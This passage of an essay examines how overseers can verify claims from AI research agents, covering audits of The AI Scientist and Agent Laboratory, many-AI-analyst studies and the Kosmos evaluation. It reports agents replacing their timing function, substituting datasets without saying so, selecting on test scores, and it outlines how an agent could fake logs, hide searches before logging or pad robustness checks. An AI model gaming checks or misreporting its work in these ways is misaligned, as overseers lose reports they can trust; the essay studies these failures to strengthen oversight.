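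The people who build these tools acknowledge this limit. Meng and colleagues write that their checks cover "structural integrity, not scientific correctness or novelty", and that a real citation may not support the claim attached to it. Shen and colleagues say that a repository can be internally consistent and still rest on flawed assumptions or an unsuitable design. Keita and Homan write that verifying an experiment's numbers does not make up for poor controls.

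The value of tracing a claim therefore depends on why agents' claims tend to be false. Suppose half of an agent's claims are true, and half of the false ones are false because they match no record. A perfect tracing check would pass every true claim and 50% of the false ones, which raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 67%. If a newer agent kept better records but designed experiments just as badly, perhaps only 10% of its false claims would match no record. The same check would then pass 90% of the false claims, and a pass would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only 53%.

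Agents could quickly learn to produce mismatches that the checks miss if developers train them on those checks. Chen and colleagues suggest using FabScore's results as a training reward to discourage fabrication. That would probably reduce careless mismatches, but it would also reward an agent for any mismatch that FabScore does not detect, which may be about half of all mismatches.

### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

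An agent that writes its own records can make them agree with its paper. EviBound's agents do their own logging, so one could log an accuracy of 94% without training anything. Chen calls the system's evidence tamper-resistant because nobody can fake a run identifier without logging a run, but that doesn't prevent an agent from logging a false result. Keita and Homan make the same complaint about MLflow and similar tools, where the author decides what to log and can edit the records before sharing them.

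Science One only partly protects its records from the solving agent. The evaluator's scores go into a read-only record, but the agent keeps the experimental log as it works, and the verifier matched the 627 numbers to that log. The match shows only that the paper agrees with the agent's notes, so the audit's independent rerun of the main score is much better evidence.

Some of the kernel-writing agents replaced the function that timed them, so agents may also tamper with their logs. It is safer for a separate program to make the record during the run and for someone else to store it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* calls for automatic records mainly because nobody can write up thousands of overnight runs afterwards. Automatic recording also prevents the agent from deciding what the record contains.

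Keita and Homan built a program of this kind, K-Veritas. It monitors a run from outside and records the code, the output and how heavily the run used the hardware. It then sends a hash of this record to an external service, which signs it with a key that the author never has. Any later change to the record invalidates the signature. The service also counts every run made under the program, including failures, so an author can't leave out bad runs without being noticed.

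When K-Veritas monitors an agent, chosen kinds of actions, such as editing a file, can't take effect until they are recorded. Keita and Homan say that telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because it could act without logging the action.

An agent can still get around this. It could do extra runs on a machine that K-Veritas doesn't monitor, or write a script that keeps the chip busy and prints any numbers the agent chooses. An agent that controls the operating system could feed the program false readings. Keita and Homan argue only that the system makes cheating harder, since without it an author needs only a text editor. This deters agents less than people, because agents can easily write a convincing script.

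Whoever holds the signing key must also be trustworthy. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that the keyholder can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. If the agent can access the key, a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the record since the agent signed it.

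## The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory: leaked data and selective reporting

A signed record can show that a number came from a real run, but the number can still mislead. The agent may have trained its method on some of the test questions, or reported only the best of twenty runs. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for such faults in two well-known research agents, The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory.

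Sakana AI, the company that made the CUDA Engineer, developed the AI Scientist with several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a system that takes a broad topic in machine learning, proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, runs experiments and writes a paper. The system tries many versions of each experiment in parallel. At the end of each of four stages, a language model picks the most promising version, and the next stage builds on it.

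In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies the idea. Language models in roles such as "PhD" and "Postdoc" then review the literature, plan the experiments, write the code and draft the report. The system keeps a collection of its best programs, and a language model scores each new one from 0 to 1. Both systems therefore make many attempts and choose among them.

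### What the workshop reviewers missed

In 2025, The AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, but the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

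This was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass such a review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so passing is fairly weak evidence that a paper is sound. Even if reviewers accepted every sound paper, the share of sound papers would be at most 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) times as high among accepted papers as among all submissions. If half the submissions were sound, at most 71% of the accepted papers would be.

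The accepted paper tested a way to help neural networks work out arithmetic expressions they had not seen before. The AI Scientist added a term to the training procedure and reported that it did not help. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test set was also in the training set. The code had drawn both sets at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the Nature paper. This overlap is a form of data leakage, in which test information reaches the method being tested.

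Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, but here it could have hidden a real benefit. Suppose the new term raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on new expressions and made no difference on memorized ones. Only 43% of the test expressions were new, so the measured gain would be 4.3 points. The paper's negative result may well be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

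Two of the three reviewers allowed the developers to publish their reviews. Both recommended acceptance and suggested further experiments, but neither mentioned the overlap. It's hard to blame them for that, since the fault was in the code and they were judging the paper.

Automated reviewers are not an obvious improvement. Sakana's team built one that agreed with conference decisions about as often as people agree with each other, but it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected for its 2025 conference. When another conference had a second human committee judge some of its submissions, that committee accepted only 17% of the papers the first had rejected. Schmidgall and colleagues found that automated reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8.

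### Four tests with an invented puzzle

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests whether the two systems follow the ordinary rules of machine-learning research. The language models had probably seen existing datasets in training, so Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle. Each item is a row of colored shapes, labeled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labeled examples.

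Luo and colleagues built a separate test for each of four faults:

1. Poor choice of benchmarks. They offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, in random order and under random names, and asked the system to pick four. They also gave a "previous best" score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. A system that wanted impressive results could pick the easy datasets.
2. Data leakage. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly should then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a higher score is suspicious.
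3. Misuse of metrics. They defined two equally reasonable ways to score a program, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colors. They then flipped labels so that one score would come out lower, and checked whether the system reported only the higher one.
4. Selection after seeing results. They took five of a system's own experiments and reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. (Validation data are for comparing versions during development, while test data are for a final check.) They then asked the system's selection step to choose the best experiment. If it ignored test scores, as it should, the reversal would make no difference.

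The audit tested version 2 of The AI Scientist, which also wrote the workshop paper:

| Fault | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | Chose the first four on the list in 82% of runs | Made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth, against 18% without the previous scores |
| Data leakage | No use of test data in training, but 1 of 20 scores above the limit | No use of test data in training, but 5 of 20 scores above the limit |
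| Misuse of metrics | Choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions | Used neither metric in 40% of runs |
| Selection after seeing results | Chose the worst experiment in 10% of trials after the reversal, up from 1% | Chose it in 49% of trials, up from none |

The benchmark results look more like carelessness than cheating. The list was in random order, so picking the first four datasets did not favor easy ones. In real use, however, whoever wrote the list would in effect choose the benchmarks. The AI Scientist did favor easy datasets, but these also had the highest previous scores, which are the hardest to beat.

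The choice of metrics doesn't look like cheating either. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist was deliberately hiding a bad score. When the shape-weighted score came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering of the two metrics. It chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist often replaced both metrics with others, such as training loss.

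Selection after seeing results is the most serious of the four problems. In nearly half of the trials, The AI Scientist preferred the experiment that was worst in training and validation, because it had the best test score. The trials show that test scores strongly influence which experiment a system reports, but because the scores were altered, they don't measure how often the systems' real papers report false findings.

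Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, with models that are now old. Newer models may make better choices, but they won't fix a selection step that the developers designed with access to the test scores.

### What "making up data" meant

Luo and colleagues read the code and found that the scores above the limit arose because the systems had replaced the dataset. Some runs used only part of it, and others generated new data. Three of The AI Scientist's runs reported 100% accuracy on test sets where a model that had learned the rule perfectly would have scored 80% or 70%.

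According to the execution logs, Agent Laboratory generated its own data in one run to make training or prototyping faster. The final paper didn't mention this, so a reader would have thought the score came from the supplied benchmark. That run scored 66%, below its limit of 70%, so the flipped labels alone would not have exposed the substitution.

In May 2026, Science covered the audit under the headline "AI Agents May Be Skilled Researchers—But Not Always Honest Ones". The article reports the same results rather than a second study. Its opening, reproduced by Library Learning Space (2026), describes a conference talk by Nihar Shah, one of the audit's three authors, and notes that the team had already posted the results. The article says that both systems made up data and engaged in "p-hacking", which means running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome.

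Some accounts of the audit go further than the paper. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* says the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, but the reason recorded in the logs was speed. In a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said the systems look at test data during training, while the paper reports that neither did. The paper is the better source because it gives the results of each run. It still found that some of the papers the systems wrote misled readers about where the data came from.

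The developers did not dispute the main results. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called them "worth taking seriously". Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team was not advocating that people publish the system's output as is.

### Planted faults as a test of the experiment

The flipped labels are a good example of Franklin's second strategy, which requires an experiment to show an artifact that ought to be there, such as the spectrum of the oil in a chemist's paste. A score that doesn't reflect the flipped labels can't be a proper measurement on that test set.

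An overseer can also calculate how large the effect should be. If a program is right about a fraction *a* of the true labels, and the overseer flips a fraction *q* of them at random, the expected score is

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*.

The first part counts the correct answers whose labels are unchanged, and the second counts the wrong answers that match a flipped label. A program with 95% accuracy should therefore score about 77% when 20% of the labels are wrong. The overseer can keep both versions of the test set and run the agent's program on each. If the score stays at 95% on the altered version, the program either had access to the altered labels or used different data.

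A dishonest agent could still pass this test. Luo and colleagues told the systems that the "previous best" was 80% or 70%, which was exactly the limit, and asked them to demonstrate improvements. This put the systems under pressure, because they could not honestly score much higher. In 34 of the 40 runs, the reported score was at or below the limit, which is mildly encouraging. But a dishonest agent would also have known to stop at 79%. An overseer who uses this test should keep the limit secret.

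Each planted fault can also reveal only certain problems. Flipping test labels would not have revealed the duplicates in the workshop paper's dataset, because a network that had memorized the right answers would still be marked wrong on the flipped items. To test for that kind of leakage, the overseer could copy a few hundred test items into the training data and see whether the agent reports them. If it does, the overseer has some reason to believe the agent when it later says that a dataset has no duplicates.

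### Reviewing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also planted faults to test a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a reviewer. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 research projects by the two systems, half of them with the fault. Gemini looked for the fault in each project twice, once with only the paper and once with the paper, execution logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
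|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The reviewer was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

By these figures, the reviewer without the logs passed 56% of the projects that lacked the fault and 53% of those that had it. The ratio of these rates is 1.05, so a pass raises the chance that a project is free of the fault from 50% to only 51%. With the logs, the rates are 70% and 22%, the ratio is 3.2, and a pass raises the chance to 76%. A pass with the logs is better evidence, but still far from enough to rely on by itself.

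False alarms would also be a problem if faults were rare. Suppose 10 of every 100 projects have a particular fault. The reviewer with logs would flag about 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 sound projects. Somebody would have to check all of the roughly 35 flagged projects, and more than three-quarters of the warnings would be wrong.

The reviewer may do worse on real misconduct than it did in this test. Data leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and then edited the logs to match, which an agent trying to hide the leakage wouldn't do. The test also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much the logs would help people.

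Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. This seems clearly right, because the paper alone was almost useless for finding these faults. *AI scientists produce results* similarly finds that an evaluation based only on outcomes can't detect failures in agents' reasoning.

### Why the number of tries matters

Logs are especially useful for finding selective reporting, which is trying many analyses and reporting only the favorable ones. A standard statistical test at the 5% level wrongly reports an effect in one of every 20 cases where there is none. If an agent tests 20 false hypotheses independently, the chance that none of them passes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

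1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tries:

| Independent tries | Chance of a false success at the 5% level | Stricter level that keeps the chance near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% |

The particle physicists who tightened their limit in the 1960s had the same problem. At the old limit of three standard deviations, 1,000 graphs with one tested bin each would produce 2.7 false peaks on average (1,000 × 0.27%). At the new limit of four, they would produce 0.06. But if physicists looked at 50 bins on every graph, they could still expect about three false peaks at the new limit. They could choose a sensible limit only because they knew roughly how many graphs the field was producing.

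An overseer who sees a single favorable result needs to know whether the agent ran the test once or many times, because the reported result could look the same either way. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and the test detects a real effect 80% of the time and passes a false hypothesis 5% of the time. If the agent ran the test once, a true hypothesis was 16 times as likely to pass as a false one (0.8 ÷ 0.05), and a success raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 80%. If the agent ran it on 20 independent datasets and reported the best result, a false hypothesis had a 64% chance of passing at least once. The ratio is then at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, and a success raises the probability to no more than about 28%.

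Machine-learning papers often report an accuracy without any statistical test, but the same problem arises. Suppose an agent makes 20 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and measures them on test sets of 1,000 items. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 82.4%. An agent that picks the version with the highest test score can then report an improvement of 2.4 points even though all the versions are equally accurate. Versions tested on the same items tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

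Research agents routinely make this many attempts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating and evaluating about ten ideas per starting paper to get one success, and mentions another project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real innovations. If someone had tested all 5,000 once at the 5% level, about 250 of the failures would have passed by chance, roughly twelve for every real innovation.

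The accepted workshop paper also went through several rounds of selection. Yamada and colleagues report that people chose one of 25 ideas, then one of 8 experiments, then one of 24 write-ups. They weren't selecting for a positive result, and the paper reported a negative one, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply directly. But readers couldn't have worked out these numbers from the paper itself.

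### Choosing before anything is logged

An agent's log can be complete and accurate and show one experiment, with a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the agent made 20 tries. The simplest way to hide the other 19 is to write a script that tries 20 versions and prints only the best. The log then shows a single run, although an overseer who reads the code can see the loop.

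It is harder to detect a choice that the agent made before the logging began. For example:

1. The agent loads the data in a temporary session that nobody records.
2. It tries 20 ways of analyzing them and finds one that gives a significant result.
3. It deletes the session and writes a plan that proposes only that analysis.
4. It starts the logged run, which produces the expected result on the first try.

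The code contains no loop, the log contains no failed runs, and anyone who reruns the analysis will get the reported number. Checking the paper's numbers against the records, as Science One does, would reveal no discrepancy. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

An agent can report selectively without meaning to deceive. Looking at the data before choosing an analysis is normal, and an agent may not count a quick look as a try. Several copies of an agent may also work on the same problem, with only the successful copy submitting its log. That log would be accurate, but the overseer would not see the logs of the other copies.

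Controlling access to the data is therefore safer than relying on a log of the runs. The overseer can keep the test data on a separate server and have the agent submit programs to it. The server scores and counts every submission, so the agent can't try anything on the test data without adding to the count. Fixing the method in advance also helps, but only if the agent hasn't already seen the data.

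If the agent has already had free access, the overseer may still be able to work out the maximum number of tries it could have made. If each try takes an hour on a chip and the agent had 100 chip-hours, it made at most 100 tries, and the overseer can require significance at the 0.05% level. This works only for slow experiments. An analysis that takes one second could have run 360,000 times in the same 100 hours, and the required level would then be about one in seven million. Few real effects are strong enough to pass that, so the overseer would usually do better to collect new data.

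## Many AI analysts, one dataset: agreement across methods

An overseer may never learn how many analyses an agent tried before reporting one. But the overseer can run other reasonable analyses of the same data and see whether the result still holds. Philosophers call a result robust if it holds when the method, data or assumptions change.

The best-known experiment on agreement between analysts used human teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, meaning that dark-skinned players had 31% higher odds of a red card. The 29 analyses adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors.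 Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their peers' ratings of the analyses explained the spread in estimates.

Many readers took this as evidence against the credibility of social science. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalyzed the data and questioned that conclusion. Teams in such studies may disagree partly because they estimate different quantities. Even so, someone who read only one of the 29 reports could not have known how much the others differed, and an overseer with a single report from an agent likewise cannot know how much other analyses would differ.

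### Thousands of AI analysts

Studies with many human teams are slow and expensive, but agents can repeat them cheaply. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the red-card data. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree about that. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

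The remaining analyses still disagreed. On a question about television news and political views, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. They differed in how many other factors they adjusted for, which type of regression they used, how they calculated the uncertainty, and whether they pooled several election years.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced disagreements between AI agents to individual choices of method. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large stock fund and asked six questions, such as whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both results can be right, because a fund with a rising price can trade fewer shares for more money. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation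 in the agents' answers about volume.

The choices also depended on the model. Of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, 87% used one family of statistics to measure market efficiency, while all of those running Opus 4.6 used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 of them measured volume by counting shares. The middle half of the answers about volume then spanned only 1.7 percentage points, down from 10.7. An overseer who saw only the OpenAI agents would have thought the answer was much more certain.

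Gao and Xiao also tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI systems left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it among agents using the same kind of measure, but apparently because they copied those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The same argument is unlikely to have persuaded both groups, since they switched in opposite directions.

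### When the agent knows which result is wanted

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true, which made only a modest difference. Two other versions told agents to search for supporting analyses, and the stronger one added that the user didn't care how they did it. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction than under the skeptical one. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest instruction, compared with 23% with neutral wording. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

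An agent can also bias its conclusion without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. With neutral instructions, Anthropic's Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When instructed to "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis", it did so in 18 of 20. Yet the average share of its estimates that significantly favored the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%.

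Claude Code did this mostly by leaving the rule for reaching a verdict out of its plans. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained such a rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the biased instructions only eight did, and at least ten of the twelve runs without a rule supported the hypothesis. The biased instructions barely affected OpenAI's Codex, which went from three supporting verdicts to five. An overseer can guard against missing rules by writing the rule in advance, applying it to the agent's estimates, and ignoring the agent's written conclusion.

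These instructions openly asked for bias, so the results don't show that agents behave this way by default. But a more ordinary request can also lead to false findings. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 54%, which is about the chance of getting at least one significant result from 15 independent tests.

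Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction, which uses the fact that an overseer can reset an agent and run it again:

1. Run the agent's final code on many random subsamples of the data. Separate the subsamples that give a p-value at least as small as the one the agent reported from those that don't.
2. Start the agent afresh on subsamples of both kinds, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.
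3. If it chooses that analysis more often when the result looks good, raise the p-value.

Let *a* be the share of favorable subsamples on which the agent chooses the analysis again, and *b* the share of the others. The corrected value is

*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the agent reports *p* = 0.03 and makes the same choice on 60% of the favorable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 ÷ 0.212, or about 0.085, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the two shares are equal, *p* stays the same.

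In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%. The agents' own corrections failed because they adjusted for a list of analyses that itself depended on the data. On a version of the immigration data, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

The method suits a narrow question better than an open-ended request like "find me something interesting", because it needs many reruns and the agent has to choose the same analysis fairly often. It doesn't correct for a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results. An agent could also behave differently if it recognized a rerun, although subsamples of ordinary data would give it few clues.

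### Which agreement counts

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argued that scientists use agreement between methods to separate what is real from what the methods produce. On this account, the methods need to fail for different reasons. If three methods each have an independent 20% chance of misleading us, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The agreement between Hacking's two microscopes is persuasive for the same reason.

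Analyses of one dataset are rarely that independent. If there is also a 10% chance of a flaw in the data that would mislead every analysis, the chance that all three mislead us is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%. More analyses could bring that chance closer to 10% but never below it.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, makes the more basic objection that different methods usually disagree. For example, when he was writing, doctors' experience suggested that influenza spreads through close contact, while mathematical models suggested it could spread through the air. Nobody had a systematic way to weigh a model against years of seeing patients. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because using several methods created the problem. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, responds that robustness is still valuable as an aim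 of inquiry.

Stegenga adds that agreement across methods can support a false conclusion. Biologists prepared bacteria for the electron microscope in several ways and saw a structure, the mesosome, that they now consider an artifact. Philosophers dispute the history of this case. It can also illustrate the value of robustness, because biologists exposed the artifact by showing that it depended on how they prepared the sample.

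Schupbach's account in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* makes the problem more manageable. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause, and then powdered minerals, which ruled out any vital force. These experiments shared most of their equipment and could have failed together, so they weren't independent in Wimsatt's sense. For Schupbach, each new one added support because it eliminated a particular rival explanation.

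This is close to Franklin's Sherlock Holmes strategy. For each extra analysis, an overseer can ask which rival explanation, if true, would have produced a different result. This approach doesn't fully answer Stegenga's objection, because someone still has to judge which rivals are serious, but that is usually easier than deciding how much weight to give a whole method.

### Eight analyses of a tutoring program

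Suppose that an agent reports that two tutoring programs, A and B, raise exam scores. Its analysis involved three choices, each with two options:

- Ignore students' earlier grades or adjust for them. Stronger students may have signed up.
- Leave out students who quit the program or count them. Struggling students may have quit.
- Compare average scores or median scores. A few extreme scores may have raised the average.

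Three two-way choices make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. The table gives the estimated gain in exam points from each one, and any gain above 3 points is statistically significant:

| Earlier grades | Students who quit | Comparison | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Leave out | Average | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Ignore | Leave out | Median | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Ignore | Count | Average | 5.0 | 2.4 |
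| Ignore | Count | Median | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Adjust | Leave out | Average | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Adjust | Leave out | Median | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Adjust | Count | Average | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Adjust | Count | Median | 4.0 | −0.1 |

Program A's gain is significant in all eight analyses. Program B's is significant in only two, both of which ignore earlier grades and leave out the students who quit. Program B probably shows a significant gain in those two because it attracted stronger students and lost weaker ones. If the agent reported only the first row, the programs would look almost equally good.

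The last two rows deserve the most weight because they address both serious rival explanations, and they show no effect for program B. It would therefore be a mistake to count the eight analyses as equal votes and give B a 25% chance of working. For a third program, significant gains in only those two rows would be better evidence than significant gains in the other six.

Eight significant results for program A are also much weaker evidence than significant results from eight separate studies. If the tests were independent, a useless program would pass all eight about four times in 100 billion. But the tests all use the same students, so a lucky sample could raise all eight estimates at once, and the chance of passing all eight could be close to the 5% chance of passing one.

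Gao and Xiao had agents run 1,755 analyses of this kind across ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The effect usually kept its direction but often lost its significance. For two papers, no analysis supported the published conclusion at the required significance level. For one paper, 58% of the analyses that used its own definition of the outcome supported its conclusion, compared with 2% of those that used another definition. These figures depend on AI judgments about which analyses were valid and which statistical test was right, so Gao and Xiao warn against treating them as verdicts on the papers.

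### How to fake agreement

An agent can inflate the number of analyses that support a finding by adding near-duplicates. Program B has two favorable analyses out of eight. If the agent runs each favorable one in ten trivially different versions, for example by changing the rounding or moving a cutoff slightly, it can report that 20 of 26 analyses support the program. Gao and Xiao's measure is vulnerable to this because it counts every analysis once, however similar it is to the others. Duplicates can also arise without any intent to mislead. Alizadeh and colleagues found that 35% of Claude Code's statistical models were identical to another of its models, mostly because it repeated checks on one preferred analysis. The padding becomes obvious when overseers ask which rival explanation each analysis rules out.

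Analyses can also agree because they all share the same flaw. If program A's tutors had seen the exam questions, all eight analyses would show a gain, and so would any number of further analyses that left this problem uncorrected. For one of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, 91 of the 192 analyses supported the paper's conclusion, but only one of those 91 passed a placebo test, which looks for an effect before there should be one. The other 90 were probably picking up a difference that already existed.

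The agent can also leave out the analyses that disagree. It could present the first two rows of the table as a robustness check, truthfully say that program B's gain holds for both averages and medians, and never mention earlier grades. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports similar behavior in agents asked to try "alternative defensible approaches" and choose the one closest to a published result. They searched for the expected answer and presented the search as a test of robustness.

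A set of analyses can lack dissenting results even when nobody has hidden any. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. The wording of the task may explain part of this difference. Using models from at least two companies, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends, helps somewhat, but models from different companies can still overlook the same methods. It is safer for someone other than the analyst to list the possible methods before seeing any results. Gao and Xiao use one agent to write the list and another to judge it, though a method that neither thinks of still goes untested.

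### Requiring agents to attack their own results

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* goes further and proposes that no agent-assisted claim from existing data should count as complete without the best available attempt to refute it. Its main argument is that agents make such attempts much easier. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own results, but doing so took time they could have spent on another paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily.

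The paper's demonstration unintentionally shows how this could go wrong. Two agents analyzed the same health survey. One was told to find a link between vitamin D and depression, the other was told to find none, and both succeeded. For each 10 nmol/L of extra vitamin D in the blood, the first agent estimated that scores on a 27-point depression scale were 0.045 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068 lower. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. This interval is wider and includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis is less precise than the first and doesn't refute it.

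A refutation attempt is therefore worth little unless it would probably have succeeded against a false claim, which is Mayo's idea of a severe test. The odds formula shows how much this matters. Suppose half of an agent's claims are true:

| Kind of refutation attempt | False claims it breaks | True claims it breaks | Chance that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and fair | 80% | 20% | 80% |
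| Half-hearted | 10% | 5% | 51% |
| Searches until something fails | 95% | 90% | 67% |

An agent rewarded for getting its claim accepted has an incentive to choose the half-hearted kind, while an agent rewarded for breaking claims may choose the last kind, which also rejects nine in ten true findings. The requirement makes most sense if a separate agent attacks the claim and someone sets the rules for a successful refutation beforehand. An overseer can measure how good the attacker is by testing it on claims already known to be true or false.

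Gao and Xiao's work gives some reason to think this can succeed. General reviews did little for their 150 agents, but in the study of published papers, a reviewer agent with the narrower job of checking the analysis code found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and around 40 other major ones. One agent had built a placebo test that was contaminated by the real effect, and the reviewer agent caught this before the human reviewers did.

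A working system called POPPER also designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis and combines their results while limiting false positives. *Sound Agentic Science* reports that POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and much faster. But POPPER works only with existing databases, and reanalysis can't reveal a measurement error that affects every record. The paper therefore recommends that agents design new experiments too, and that their findings in empirical science be treated as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Requiring an experiment seems too strict for questions where none is possible, such as the effects of past immigration. For those questions, a second dataset that someone else collected in a different way can rule out some of the errors that reanalysis can't.

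## Kosmos and a yeast laboratory: tests in the physical world

New experiments cost money and can take months, so most research agents work only with existing data. One of the best known is Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific described in November 2025 with researchers from FutureHouse and several universities. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question. Kosmos runs data-analysis and literature-search agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

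To find out how accurate the reports are, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of them and asked expert scientists to judge each one. The judges did not see Kosmos's code or citations. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The counts here follow from the paper's percentages:

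| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Hiding the code from the judges was a good decision, because a judge who reads it may repeat the agent's mistake. But Kosmos's developers chose the judges and the three reports, which they call representative. Developers can easily pick better reports than average without meaning to, so it would have been safer for an outsider to draw the reports at random. Statements from the same report may also share an error, so 102 statements from three reports are less informative than 102 independent statements would be.

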